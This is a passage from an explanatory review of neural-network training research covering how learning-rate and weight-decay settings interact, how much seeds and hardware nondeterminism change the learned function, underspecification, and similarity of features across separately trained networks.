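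G must also stay roughly constant for long enough that the length of w can adjust, but it can differ between settings because it cancels out of the formula for the angle. Sadrtdinov, Lobacheva and colleagues (2025), in *Can Stationary Distributions of Scale-Invariant Neural Networks Be Described by the Thermodynamics*, compared scale-invariant networks to a gas, starting from a model in which the gradient noise has a fixed strength. *Finite-step statistical mechanics of scale-invariant learning* (2026) points out that this strength varies in real networks, mainly with the product ηλ, so the simple gas law fails. The formula for the angle does not depend on that law.

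Real training often ends before the balance is complete. When the learning rate drops by a factor k, the balanced length falls by the fourth root of k, and Wan and colleagues calculate that plain gradient descent needs at least

ln(k) / (4ηλ)

steps to get there, where η is the new rate. Momentum of 0.9 makes this ten times faster. For a drop from 0.1 to 0.01 with λ = 0.0001, that still means about 58,000 steps, and for the next drop, to 0.001, about 580,000. In their ImageNet run, the angle reached its new value within 15 passes after the first drop, but never did after the later ones. When the researchers also divided the weights by the fourth root of 10 at each drop, the angle matched the formula at once.

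At the start of training, the size of the weights and the learning rate matter only through the ratio ‖w‖²/η, so a higher learning rate has the same effect as smaller initial weights. Li, Lyu and Arora infer that the initial learning rate matters little in the long run. They observed that networks with batch normalisation and weight decay, if trained long enough, reach a state whose performance depends only on ηλ and not on earlier learning rates. This seems to conflict with the ResNet-18 experiments of Sadrtdinov, Kodryan and colleagues, in which the initial rate had a lasting effect on the features a network used. However, the two groups measured different things and trained for different lengths of time. Li, Lyu and Arora also found that the weights still depend heavily on the starting point after an ordinary amount of training, so networks with the same performance need not have learned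 the same function.

The angle also depends on the optimiser. For AdamW, which applies the decay separately from the gradient, Kosson and colleagues derive an angle that again depends on √(ηλ). For Adam with the penalty inside the loss, the angle depends on the size of the gradients and grows with the cube root of η²λ, so doubling η and halving λ increases the angle by 26%. The derivation for these optimisers simplifies training to a random walk dominated by noise, but Kosson and colleagues report that the predictions hold well for a variety of networks.

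### Changing two settings at once

The ResNet-50 runs by Gontijo-Lopes and colleagues allow a check of the product rule, though they were not designed to test it. The defaults appear to have been the usual learning rate of 0.1 and weight decay of 0.0001. The researchers changed each setting alone and then both in opposite directions.

| Learning rate | Weight decay | Product | ImageNet accuracy |
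|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.0001 | 0.00001 | 76.2% |
| 0.01 | 0.0001 | 0.000001 | 69.9% |
| 0.1 | 0.001 | 0.0001 | 72.1% |
| 0.01 | 0.001 | 0.00001 | 73.9% |
| 1.0 | 0.0001 | 0.0001 | 73.5% |
| 0.1 | 0.00001 | 0.000001 | 74.1% |
| 1.0 | 0.00001 | 0.00001 | 75.7% |
| 0.2 | 0.00005 | 0.00001 | 76.4% |

A learning rate of 0.01 alone lowered accuracy by 6.3 percentage points, and a weight decay of 0.001 alone lowered it by 4.1. With both changes, accuracy was 73.9%, higher than with either change alone and above the roughly 66% expected if the effects added up. When both settings were changed in the opposite direction, accuracy was 75.7%, compared with about 71% expected from adding the effects. Accuracy did not fully return to 76.2% in either case, possibly because the output layer and the biases do not follow the rule.

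Van Laarhoven found the same pattern in a four-layer CNN on CIFAR-10. Test error was roughly constant when the product of learning rate and weight decay was constant, and the best learning rate was inversely proportional to the weight decay. When van Laarhoven reset the weights to length 1 after every step, the weight decay setting hardly mattered, except at large values.

We therefore can't judge whether a weight decay of 0.001 is too strong for a normalised network without knowing the learning rate. People who follow the rule of thumb of raising the learning rate in proportion to the batch size usually leave the weight decay λ unchanged, as *Online Normalization for Training Neural Networks* observes. With four times the batch size, four times the learning rate and the same λ, each step turns the weights only twice as far.

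Not every pair of settings interacts this strongly. *Design Choices That Matter* (Gholami Shiri, Tuba and colleagues, 2026) splits the variation in existing networks' performance on aerial and satellite images into a part for each design choice and a part for each combination. The first comparison covered 48 CNN-based models that differed in architecture, in whether training updated all layers or only the last, and in whether the network or a separate classifier made the prediction. Single choices accounted for most of the variation, in some cases more than 80%, and the three-way combination accounted for almost none. In a second comparison, of 20 models that included transformers, the combination of architecture and starting weights accounted for 8 to 20% of the variation.

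The study compared these broad choices but did not vary learning rate or weight decay. It found that the most important choice depended on the data. Updating all layers mattered most on large collections, while the older VGG networks beat the deeper ResNets on a set of only 216 images.

*Hyperparameter Loss Surfaces Are Simple Near their Optima* (Lourie, 2025) shows that the relation between hyperparameters and performance is complicated in general, but can be described by a few numbers near the best settings, including in image classification. This makes accurate settings easier to find. However, hyperparameters may still interact near the best settings, and equally accurate settings may still lead to different functions.

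Searching one setting at a time can miss good combinations. *Improved Automatic Target Recognition in Synthetic Aperture Sonar Imagery* (2026) added augmentations to a ConvNeXt network one by one and kept those that helped. This left only zoom, which raised average precision from 78.6 to 79.1 but lowered the F1 score, another measure of accuracy, from 87.7 to 86.9. Such a search cannot find two augmentations that help only together. In the same study, combining weight decay, augmentation and randomly skipped layers, with settings tuned for each network, improved every network.

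### How much each kind of change matters

Accuracy alone is not enough to measure how far a setting changes the learned function, so Gontijo-Lopes and colleagues compared errors. They measured how the errors of 82 models differed from those of one base network, a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet with RandAugment, which randomly distorts the training images. Their measure, error inconsistency, is the share of test images that exactly one of the two networks classifies correctly. Two networks with 76% accuracy and completely independent errors would have an error inconsistency of about 0.36. For the main comparison, they kept only models with 74 to 78% accuracy, so that differences in accuracy would not dominate the results.

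| What differs from the base network | Error inconsistency |
|---|---|
| Seed only | 0.085 |
| Hyperparameters | 0.085 to 0.113 |
| Architecture | 0.103 to 0.147 |
| Training objective (two models) | 0.125 to 0.128 |
| Dataset | 0.125 to 0.230 |

ALIGN, which learned from pairs of images and captions and never trained on ImageNet labels, had the largest value. Averaging its predictions with the base network's gave 83.4% accuracy, although neither model exceeded 77% alone. Networks with different architectures also made different errors, but these were not concentrated in any particular group of categories. A version of CLIP, by contrast, was better than the base network on human-made objects and worse on animals and other natural things.

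The differences between the networks' features followed a similar order. The researchers combined features from the base network and a second network, picked the most varied ones, and trained a linear classifier on them. They needed 2,304 features to reach 76% accuracy when the second network differed only in its seed, 2,057 when it differed in hyperparameters, 1,392 when it differed in architecture, and 512 when it differed in dataset.

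The categories overlap, so their order is not a reliable ranking of causes. A model with a new architecture usually has new hyperparameters to suit it. The models trained on other datasets often differ in objective, architecture and hyperparameters too, so ALIGN's 0.230 reflects all these changes together. The boundaries between categories are also debatable. The researchers count a ResNet with twice as many layers and half the width as a change of hyperparameters, although most people would call it a new architecture. A vision transformer trained on ImageNet scored 0.147 in the architecture group, while a smaller one trained on a larger version of ImageNet scored only 0.125 in the dataset group. The training objective group has only two models, so its place in the order is very uncertain.

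Some of the divergence among hyperparameter settings also comes from lower accuracy. As the dropout rate rose from 0.1 to 0.7, error inconsistency grew from 0.085 to 0.106, but accuracy fell from 76.9% to 74.5%. Two networks with different accuracies must differ on some images. Error inconsistency also does not count images to which both networks give wrong but different labels.

Raising the learning rate to offset a lower weight decay can restore accuracy without restoring the learned function. With a learning rate of 1.0 and a weight decay of 0.00001, ResNet-50 recovered almost all of its accuracy, but its error inconsistency was 0.101, about the same as with the low weight decay alone (0.103). The milder change, to 0.2 and 0.00005, gave 0.086, almost the same as changing only the seed (0.085). These are single runs, so small differences between them mean little. Even the most disruptive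 hyperparameter change in the matched group raised the inconsistency only to 0.113, and changing the seed alone produced about three quarters of that amount.

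## How much the function changes between identical training runs

Two runs of one training configuration produce different networks if their seeds differ. For *On the Reproducibility of Neural Network Predictions*, Bhojanapalli, Wilber and colleagues (2021) trained a version of ResNet-50 on ImageNet ten times. The networks all reached about 76% accuracy, but two of them gave different labels to 15.2% of the test images on average, a share called the pairwise disagreement. Their figures imply that exactly one network in a pair was right on about 8.9% of the images, close to the 8.5% that Gontijo-Lopes and colleagues measured when they changed the seed. On the remaining 6.3%, both networks gave wrong but different labels.

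### Five sources of randomness

The seed determines the initial weights, the order of the training images, the random crops and flips, and the units that dropout switches off at each step. Researchers can give each of these its own seed and vary them separately.

The fifth source, the order of additions on a graphics processor, is not controlled by a seed. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so the result of a sum can depend on the order of the additions. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, 100,000,000 + 1 − 100,000,000 gives 0, because storable numbers near 100,000,000 are 8 apart and the 1 is lost to rounding. Subtracting first gives 1. As Morin and Willetts (2020) explain in *Non-Determinism in TensorFlow ResNets*, a graphics processor adds numbers in whatever order they become available, so the same program can give slightly different results each time.

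### One weight, changed by the smallest possible amount

In *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization*, Summers and Dinneen (2021) measured the effect of each source of nondeterminism separately. For each source, they trained 100 networks that differed only in that source. Each network was a 14-layer ResNet trained on CIFAR-10 for 500 passes through the data, which gave about 90% accuracy.

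They then looked for the smallest change that would have the same effect. In each of another 100 runs, they changed one randomly chosen weight to the next number the computer can represent, for example from −0.0066514308 to −0.0066514313.

| What differed between runs | Standard deviation of accuracy (points) | Pairwise disagreement | Accuracy gained by averaging two networks (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
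| Initial weights | 0.23 | 10.7% | 1.82 |
| Order of images | 0.25 | 10.6% | 1.81 |
| Augmentation | 0.23 | 10.7% | 1.83 |
| Arithmetic on the graphics processor | 0.22 | 10.5% | 1.76 |
| All four | 0.26 | 10.7% | 1.82 |
| One weight, by the smallest step | 0.21 | 10.6% | 1.82 |

Any one of the four sources is enough to produce nearly all the variation, and so is a change in the tenth decimal place of one weight. If each source contributed an independent share, all four together would give a standard deviation of about 0.47, but the measured value was 0.26. This ResNet had no dropout, but Summers and Dinneen also trained a small language model with dropout and other random operations. Varying those operations led to 17.3% disagreement, the same as varying the initial weights.

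In one pair of runs, the two networks' accuracies differed by 0.18 percentage points after the first pass through the data. After the third pass, one network was at 41.27% and the other at 30.85%. They finished at 90.0% and 90.12%, even though networks trained this way disagree on about a tenth of the test images.

### Why small differences grow

When two runs see the same batches in the same order, each step of gradient descent multiplies a small gap between their weights by 1 − ηa, the factor from the stability limit, where η is the learning rate and a is the curvature of the loss. In a linear model with an ordinary loss, a is never negative, so the gap cannot grow if the learning rate is low enough. The two-weight model from earlier shows the limiting case, where a is zero and the gap stays the same. Its starting points (0, 0) and (2, −1) differ by (2, −1), and so do its end points (1,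 2) and (3, 1), because the loss is flat in that direction. When Summers and Dinneen changed one weight of a linear classifier by the smallest step, no test label changed in any run. With a single fully connected hidden layer, the same change led to 23.4% disagreement.

The loss of a network with hidden layers also has ridges, where the curvature is negative and the factor exceeds 1, so two runs on either side of a ridge move apart. If a gap of 5 · 10⁻¹⁰ grew by 10% per step, it would reach 0.1 after about 200 steps, or two passes through CIFAR-10 with the batches of 512 used here. Real training is less regular. Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025), in *The Butterfly Effect*, found that the distance between two runs does not grow exponentially over the course of training.

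Kwok and colleagues trained a network up to a chosen point, copied it, changed the copy slightly, and then trained both with identical batches and augmentation. To see how far the two had diverged, they gradually blended one set of weights into the other and measured how much the loss rose along the way. Changing a single weight reliably led to a rise if the change was made early in training, but not if it was made later. A rise means the two networks had ended up in different valleys of the loss. Wider or shallower networks and a longer warm-up, in which the learning rate starts low and gradually increases, made training more stable but did not remove the early instability.

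Summers and Dinneen, by contrast, found that the beginning of training was not especially sensitive. When they kept 100 runs identical for the first 50 of 500 passes, the final accuracies varied almost as much as when the runs differed from the start. The two results are compatible because Summers and Dinneen introduced new random differences at every later step, while Kwok and colleagues made only one small change. Kwok and colleagues also found that larger changes can still separate two runs after small ones no longer do.

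### Equally accurate on different images

The seed changes accuracy on the test set, but a higher score does not mean that the seed produced a better network. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with Respect to Test Sets* (Jordan, 2023) trained a nine-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10 60,000 times for each of four training lengths. After 64 passes through the training data, accuracy averaged 94.42%, with a standard deviation of about 0.15 points and a gap of 1.4 points between the best and worst runs. The quarter of the networks that did best on one half of the test set were only 0.02 points better than average on the other half.

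A simple model explains this. Suppose that ε_i is the share of runs that misclassify image i, and that an error on one image makes errors on other images neither more nor less likely. The variance of test accuracy is then

(1/n²) · Σ ε_i (1 − ε_i),

where n is the number of test images. For the 64-pass runs, this predicts a standard deviation of 0.145 points, and the measured value was 0.149. The small excess shows how much the networks differ in their accuracy on the underlying distribution, the unlimited supply of similar images from which the test set is a sample. Jordan estimates the standard deviation of this accuracy at 0.033 points, which makes its variance about 20 times smaller than the variance on the test set. After only 4 passes, most of the variation was genuine: the standard deviation was 0.56 points on the test set and an estimated 0.52 on the distribution.

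Equally accurate networks can misclassify different images, as two of the test images show. Of the 60,000 fully trained networks, 36.2% classified the first image correctly and 60.7% the second. If errors on the two images are independent, 21.97% of the networks should classify both correctly, and 21.83% did.

| | Second image right | Second image wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **First image right** | 21.8% | 14.4% |
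| **First image wrong** | 38.8% | 25.0% |

More than half of the networks got exactly one of the two images right. Those that got only the first right have the same score on this pair as those that got only the second right. Such differences nearly cancel in the total over 10,000 test images, but they change the answer for a person whose case depends on one image.

How often networks disagree is closely related to their error rate. Jordan uses a property called class-wise calibration: among images that 30% of runs label "cat", about 30% really are cats. If this holds for every category and percentage, a network is as likely to disagree with another network as with the true label, so the pairwise disagreement rate equals the error rate. Measurements by Summers and Dinneen and by Bhojanapalli and colleagues show where the two rates match.

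| Network and test set | Error rate | Pairwise disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-14, CIFAR-10 (Summers and Dinneen) | 10.0% | 10.7% |
| ResNet-56, CIFAR-10 (Bhojanapalli and colleagues) | 6.0% | 5.7% |
| ResNet-56, CIFAR-100 (Bhojanapalli and colleagues) | 26.7% | 26.8% |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet (Bhojanapalli and colleagues) | 24.0% | 15.2% |
| ResNet-18, ImageNet (Summers and Dinneen) | 28.1% | 20.7% |
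| ResNet-50, photographs of plants and animals (Bhojanapalli and colleagues) | 39.0% | 27.0% |

On the CIFAR sets, disagreement is almost the same as the error rate. On the larger sets, it is well below the error rate, so the networks share many errors, and retraining with another seed would not reveal them.

The relation also helps explain why wider networks disagree less. When Summers and Dinneen widened their ResNet from one-eighth to eight times the usual number of channels, disagreement fell from 40.8% to 3.8%. They could not tell whether width itself or the higher accuracy of wide networks was responsible. Bhojanapalli and colleagues found that the full lists of probabilities also differed substantially between runs, so close calls between two categories don't fully explain the disagreement.

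### Why studies disagree about the main source

Summers and Dinneen found that all sources of randomness in training matter equally, but other researchers found that one matters more. Bhojanapalli and colleagues trained a 32-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10, fixing different sources of randomness. On CPUs, disagreement between runs was 8.0% with nothing fixed, 7.9% with the same image order and augmentation, 5.7% with the same initial weights, and zero with both fixed. On GPUs, it was still 3.7% with both fixed. According to Jordan, Fort and colleagues (2019) found that initial weights mattered more than data order when the learning rate was below its best value, while Bouthillier and colleagues (2021) found that data order mattered more.

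Training length explains part of the conflict. In Jordan's 4-pass runs, varying only the initial weights gave a standard deviation of 0.38 points, compared with 0.45 when everything varied. After 64 passes, the values were 0.158 and 0.160. Jordan also multiplied a single initial weight by 1.001. In short runs, this caused 7.0 to 7.5% disagreement, compared with about 8.5% for entirely different seeds. After 128 passes, the figures were 5.14% and 5.19%. A small difference may not have time to reach its full effect in a short run.

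Training length cannot explain the results of Bhojanapalli and colleagues, who trained for 450 passes, nearly as many as Summers and Dinneen. But they raised the learning rate gradually over the first 15 passes, while Summers and Dinneen took only three. A longer warm-up makes early training more stable, so it may have kept runs with the same initial weights closer together. It would not help runs that shared only the image order, because they would start far apart. This explanation fits the results, but none of these researchers tested it by changing only the warm-up.

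The evidence on the learning rate is mixed. Fort and colleagues' finding suggests that a low rate gives the initial weights more influence. But initial weights and image order still mattered about equally when Summers and Dinneen cut their learning rate to a quarter, with disagreement of 11.7% when the initial weights differed and 11.6% when the image order did. In Jordan's experiments, doubling the best learning rate raised the standard deviation on the test set only from 0.148 to 0.168 points, but the estimated variance on the underlying distribution grew fivefold.

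The data also affect how much runs differ. On handwritten digits, where accuracy was above 99%, the smallest possible change to one weight caused 0.30% disagreement between runs, compared with 0.56% when all sources of randomness varied. Augmentation can change this variation even when accuracy is equal. Jordan lowered accuracy on CIFAR-10 to about 87.5% either by removing augmentation or by removing 80% of the training images. The runs without augmentation had 3.5 times as much variance as those with fewer images.

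Some of the conflict comes from how researchers interpret their numbers. Morin and Willetts trained ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10, with 50 runs using the same seeds and 50 using different ones. The standard deviation across the same-seed runs was 74% of that across the different-seed runs on one measure of performance and 87% on another. They concluded that the graphics processor dominates the other sources of variation, but this would follow only if the effects of the sources added up. If any disturbance is enough to produce nearly the full variation, another source tested alone could also produce about 80% of it. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) found this pattern in language models, though with only five runs per condition. The standard deviation of the loss was 0.0076 when only the initial weights varied, 0.0072 when only the data order varied and 0.0082 when both did.

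### Underspecification

A network's score on the usual test does not determine how it behaves on other kinds of images. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) call a training procedure underspecified if it can return many functions that do about equally well on test data of the same kind as the training data. This becomes a serious problem when the functions behave differently on new kinds of data.

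One of their examples is an epidemic model with two parameters, the infection rate β and the number of days D that a person stays infectious. Early in an outbreak, the number of cases grows at a rate of β − 1/D, so early case counts can be used to estimate only this difference. The values β = 0.3 and D = 10 give a rate of 0.2 per day, and so do β = 0.5 and D = 3⅓. Both pairs fit the early data equally well, but with the first pair 30% of the population is infected at the peak, and with the second only 9%. More early data would hardly help to choose between them.

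D'Amour and colleagues distinguish underspecification from a flaw in the training data that misleads every run. For example, a skin-cancer classifier learned to rely on ink marks that doctors had drawn around suspicious spots. The marks predicted the label in the training data, so a network that ignored them would have scored worse on the usual test. With underspecification, a better function can have the same test score, but nothing in the training procedure selects it.

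To test for this in image classifiers, D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 ResNet-50 networks on ImageNet, changing only the random seed. They evaluated the networks on altered versions of the test images and on ObjectNet, a set of photographs of familiar objects in unusual positions and settings.

| Test images | Average accuracy | Standard deviation (points) |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 75.9% | 0.1 |
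| Brightness changed | 60.7% | 0.3 |
| Motion blur | 10.0% | 0.7 |
| Contrast changed | 9.1% | 0.8 |
| Pixelated | 19.7% | 2.4 |
| ObjectNet | 25.9% | 0.2 |

The networks' accuracies varied about 20 times as much on pixelated images as on ordinary ones, and a network's accuracy on ordinary images did not predict its accuracy on pixelated ones. Pairs of networks disagreed on 16.0% of ImageNet images and 50.9% of ObjectNet images. Part of this increase comes from the choice of categories, since pairs disagreed on 24.5% of the ImageNet images in the 113 categories that the two datasets share. Runs of a larger CNN, first trained on 300 million other images, disagreed less on both datasets, but their disagreement still rose from 9.4% on the ImageNet images in the shared categories to 25.3% on ObjectNet.

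Jordan's finding that all seeds are nearly equally good applies only to images like those in training. Across 1,000 runs of ResNet-18 on ImageNet, the estimated standard deviation of true accuracy was 0.034 percentage points for ordinary ImageNet images, 0.179 for ObjectNet and 0.257 for sketches. Networks that did well on sketches did not tend to do well on ObjectNet, so no seed was generally robust.

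Other properties can vary far more than accuracy. *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (2026) measures the share of inputs for which a proof guarantees that small changes won't alter the network's label. This share had a standard deviation of 28.8% across ten seeds, and the best and worst seeds differed by 83%.

### Medical images

D'Amour and colleagues found similar effects in two medical classifiers built on Inception-V4, a CNN. They trained ten versions of a network that detects diabetic eye disease, starting from the same ImageNet weights but with different random weights for the final training stage. The versions varied more on images from a type of camera that was absent from the training data than on the standard test set, a difference unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.007). Two versions gave similarly reliable probabilities for the four known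 camera types, but the reliability of their probabilities clearly differed for the new type.

The evidence from their skin-condition classifier is weaker. Accuracy for some skin types varied more between versions than overall accuracy did. For one group of 798 images, the extra variation seemed unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.03), but they tested four groups and call the result exploratory.

Lockfisch, Schwethelm and colleagues (2025) studied individual diagnoses on a larger scale in *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models*. They trained 1,500 networks on five kinds of medical images: abdominal CT scans, blood cells, breast ultrasounds, retinal scans and chest X-rays. The main experiments used three CNNs and a transformer, with 50 networks for each combination of data and architecture. All 50 started from the same ImageNet weights and differed only in the initial weights of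 the last layer.

The ambiguity of a set of networks is the share of test images on which they do not all agree. With 50 networks, it ranged from 1.2% for blood cells with ConvNeXt to 50% for breast ultrasounds with EfficientNetB2. Ambiguity is not comparable with pairwise disagreement because it grows with the number of networks. Suppose that each network independently has a 2% chance of giving an unusual answer on a two-category image. Two networks would then disagree 3.9% of the time, but a set of 50 would contain at least one disagreement 64% of the time.

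To see how unstable an individual image is, Lockfisch and colleagues calculated the chance that two randomly chosen networks agree on it. If 40 of the 50 networks label a scan benign and 10 label it malignant, this chance is

(40 · 39 + 10 · 9) / (50 · 49) = 0.67.

They then adjusted this value for the number of networks and categories. Instability was concentrated in certain images, and images that most networks classified correctly tended to be stable. Some images were classified consistently but incorrectly, because all 50 networks made the same mistake.

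The evidence that the networks are "equally valid", as the title calls them, is mixed. The 95% confidence intervals for accuracy overlapped with that of the best network in all but two cases. But the ultrasound test set has only 156 images, which makes even large differences in accuracy hard to detect, and accuracies on it differed by up to 16 percentage points. In a stricter test that compares two networks image by image, only 12.2% of the other ConvNeXt networks for CT scans were indistinguishable from the best one on the test set. This test is biased toward finding differences, because the best of 50 networks owes part of its lead to luck.

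According to Jordan's formulas, the variance of test accuracy among equally good, calibrated networks that sort images into two categories should be about the error rate divided by twice the number of test images. The smallest network that Lockfisch and colleagues tested, EfficientNetB0, had an error rate of 15.3% on 156 ultrasounds. The predicted standard deviation is therefore 2.2 points, but the measured one was 3.7. Some of these networks were probably better than others, which is plausible after only 15 passes through 546 training images. For the larger EfficientNetB4, the predicted standard deviation was 1.9 points and the measured one was 1.4. EfficientNetB4 was also 4.4 points more accurate, and its share of stable images was 12.8 points higher.

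### What a fixed seed achieves

A fixed seed makes a training run repeatable if the arithmetic is also repeatable. On ordinary processors, Bhojanapalli and colleagues obtained identical weights after 10,000 steps. On graphics processors, the weights of runs with identical seeds, image order and augmentation began to differ within 100 steps. Some software libraries have a deterministic mode that prevents this, and Summers and Dinneen estimated that it reduces speed by about 15%. Even then, another computer may give a different result. Morin and Willetts found that calculations with the same seeds sometimes gave different results on different platforms and versions of TensorFlow, a widely used library for training networks.

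Repeatability helps people find programming errors and check published results. It also allows experiments like the one-weight test, which would not work if the runs also differed for other reasons. But it does not make the learned function less arbitrary, because the network may always label a scan benign when trained with seed 1 and malignant when trained with seed 2.

Using the same seed does not make a comparison between two training configurations fair either. Any change to the learning rate or the data alters the weights at the first affected step, and the runs then diverge as they would with different seeds. If each run has a standard deviation of 0.15 points, the difference between two single runs has a standard deviation of 0.21 points, even when the configurations are equally good. Averaging ten runs of each reduces that standard deviation to 0.07 points. Trying many seeds and keeping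 the one with the best test score mostly selects for luck, as Jordan's split of the test set showed.

Combining several networks makes the answer depend less on the seed. In experiments by Summers and Dinneen, pairwise disagreement fell from 10.7% for single networks to 4.1% for averages of five and 2.0% for averages of twenty. Lockfisch and colleagues used groups of two, five or ten networks, accepted an answer only when all members agreed, and left the other cases to doctors. This made the answers more accurate and, in most of their experiments, more stable, but fewer patients received an automatic answer. Requiring agreement did not catch images that every network misclassified, which were a particular problem with the chest X-rays.

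## Whether separately trained networks learn the same features

Two training runs that differ only in their seed give different labels to about 15% of ImageNet's test images, but the resulting networks may still rely on the same features. If they do, an explanation of one network helps with the next. For example, a researcher who has found the unit that detects dogs' snouts could look for its counterpart after retraining. Without shared features, researchers have to study each network from scratch.

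In 2020, Olah and colleagues proposed the universality hypothesis, which states that all networks trained for the same task are highly similar. *Revisiting the Relation Between Robustness and Universality* (Klabunde, Caspari and Lemmerich, 2025) notes that this would make interpretability research simpler, but considers the strict version unlikely. How similar the networks are depends on the layer and on how researchers compare them.

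### Ways to compare two layers

Suppose a layer has only two units and we run four images through it. The table shows the activations in network A and three other networks. Each value is the unit's activation minus its average over the four images, so some values are negative.

| Network | Unit | Image 1 | Image 2 | Image 3 | Image 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 1 | −1 | −1 |
| A | 2 | 1 | −1 | 1 | −1 |
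| B | 1 | 2 | 0 | 0 | −2 |
| B | 2 | 0 | 2 | −2 | 0 |
| C | 1 | 1 | 1 | −1 | −1 |
| C | 2 | 10 | −10 | 10 | −10 |
| D | 1 | 1.5 | 0.5 | −1.5 | −0.5 |
| D | 2 | 1.5 | −1.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 |

One-to-one matching pairs each unit of one network with a unit of another to make the correlations between their activations as high as possible. This measure matters most to someone who has labeled a unit. In an example where network B's two units are the sum and the difference of network A's two units, no pair correlates above 0.71.

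Subspace matching compares what groups of units can express together. A unit has a match if some weighted sum of the other network's units reproduces its activations with an error of at most ε times their overall size. Network A's first unit is half the sum of network B's two units, so the next layer can extract the same information from either network.

Other measures ignore individual units and compare which images produce similar activations. For centred kernel alignment (CKA), we multiply the activations for images i and j unit by unit and add up the products. This gives a number K_ij for one network and L_ij for the other, and

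CKA = Σ K_ij L_ij / √( Σ K_ij² · Σ L_ij² ),

where the sums run over all pairs of images. Representational similarity analysis (RSA), a method from neuroscience, starts from the distance between the activations for each pair of images. The two networks' lists of distances are then correlated, and the square of this correlation is the share of variation they have in common.

| Compared with A | Average correlation of best pairs | Units with a subspace match (ε = 0.3) | CKA | RSA |
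|---|---|---|---|---|
| B (units mixed) | 0.71 | 100% | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| C (one unit ten times larger) | 1.00 | 100% | 0.71 | 0.25 |
| D (an extra pattern in both units) | 0.89 | 0% | 0.78 | 0.11 |

Each measure ignores some differences. In B, the four images form the same square as in A, only rotated and enlarged, so CKA and RSA score the networks as identical. In C, dividing the next layer's weights for the second unit by ten gives exactly the same output as in A, yet RSA is only 0.25. D's units resemble A's, but each also contains a pattern that no weighted sum of A's units can produce. This leaves an error of 0.45 times the unit's size, which is above the limit, so subspace matching finds nothing in common.

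### Single units and groups of units

*Convergent Learning* (Li, Yosinski and colleagues, 2015) trained four networks based on AlexNet on ImageNet from different initial weights. All four reached 58.6 to 58.9% accuracy. For each unit in one network, the study looked for the most strongly correlated unit in the same layer of another.

| Convolutional layer | Units with no partner above a correlation of 0.5 |
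|---|---|
| 1 | 17% |
| 2 | 37% |
| 3 | 63% |
| 4 | 92% |
| 5 | 75% |

A correlation of 0.5 is a lenient standard, because one unit then accounts for only a quarter of the variation in the other. Even in the first layer, the best correlations ranged from nearly 1 down to about 0.3. Mutual information, which also captures nonlinear relationships, gave similar results.

Some units without a partner are mixtures, like those of network B. Li and colleagues trained a layer to predict each unit of one network from as few units of the other as possible. On average, it needed 4.7 of the 96 units in the first layer and 2.5 of the 256 units in the second. In layers 3 to 5, the predictions were poor even without a limit on the number of units. The researchers did not fully understand why. These layers may differ more between the networks, or predicting them may require a better method. Units may also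 lack a partner because the networks devote different numbers of units to the same subject. If one network has six units for human faces and the other has five, one of the six has no close partner.

Subspace matching finds less similarity. In *Towards Understanding Learning Representations*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2018) compared VGG and ResNet networks trained from different initial weights on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. They repeatedly removed units that had no match until only matched units remained. Few units remained in most convolutional layers, and almost none remained in deep networks. Layers near the input and the output were more alike, but their matches usually involved large groups. Wang and colleagues concluded that almost no single unit or small group recurs, even in those layers. They attributed the similarity near the output to the labels, since two accurate networks must produce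 similar outputs.

This does not necessarily contradict the many first-layer partners that Li and colleagues found, because the standards differ. Between two single units, an error limit of ε = 0.3 requires a correlation of at least 0.95, while a correlation of 0.5 leaves an error of 0.87. A large share of units can therefore pass the lenient test but fail the strict one. Wang and colleagues left open whether their networks had learned different representations or whether subspace matching was a poor measure of similarity. They also found some similarity between two untrained networks, whose random weights come from the same distribution, so a match does not always mean that both networks learned the same thing.

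### Changing only the initial weights

Neuroscientists often compare a single trained network with brain recordings. In *Individual differences among deep neural network models*, Mehrer, Spoerer and colleagues (2020) measured how much the representations in such networks vary between copies. They trained ten copies of each of two CNNs on CIFAR-10 and ten copies of AlexNet on ImageNet. The copies of each network differed only in their initial weights and saw the same images in the same order. The researchers then used representational similarity analysis (RSA) to compare the copies' representations of 1,000 test images.

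In the first layer, the copies were very similar. In deeper layers, the shared variation in distances fell to 44% for All-CNN-C, a network with nine convolutional layers, and to 71% for the other CIFAR-10 network. In AlexNet, it was lowest in the first fully connected layer, at 62%, and rose to 84% in the next. These percentages are squared correlations, so 44% corresponds to a correlation of 0.66. Training networks on entirely separate images of the same categories produced a drop of about the same size.

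Most of the differences were between images of the same category. When Mehrer and colleagues averaged the activations for each category and compared only the distances between these averages, the All-CNN-C copies shared 88% of the variation in the last layer. The training loss falls when a network separates cats from dogs, but it depends little on which two cats lie closest together. Results about how a network organises categories are therefore likely to be similar in another copy, although the picture it places closest to a given scan may differ.

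The figure of 44% also depends on the distance measure, which was one minus the correlation between two images' activations, the usual choice in neuroscience. With ordinary Euclidean distance, the copies shared 74% of the variation, and the category averages shared 95%. Euclidean distance also reflects how strongly a layer responds overall, which can hide subtler differences, so 74% is not necessarily the better estimate. Similarity fell with depth under every distance measure tested.

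The last layers of separately trained copies of All-CNN-C were most alike after the first pass through the data and became less alike as accuracy rose. Dropout partly counteracted this. A dropout rate of 0.6 during training raised the shared variation from 44% to 65%, but at 0.8 even the category averages became less consistent.

### A shared order of learning

Separately trained networks learn to classify images in a similar order, although their representations differ. Hacohen, Choshen and Weinshall (2020), in *Let's Agree to Agree*, trained 27 ResNet-50 networks on ImageNet and recorded which images each one classified correctly after each pass through the training data. If the networks had learned the images in unrelated orders, about half of them would have been right on a typical image when accuracy was 50%. Instead, throughout training, nearly all the networks were right on some images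 and nearly all were wrong on others.

To compare architectures, the researchers scored each image by how early a group of networks learned it, on average. The scores from two groups of 13 ResNet-50 networks had a correlation of 0.99. The correlation was 0.97 between ResNet-50 and DenseNet, and 0.87 between ResNet-50 and the much less accurate AlexNet. ResNet-50 first learned the images that AlexNet could learn, then learned others.

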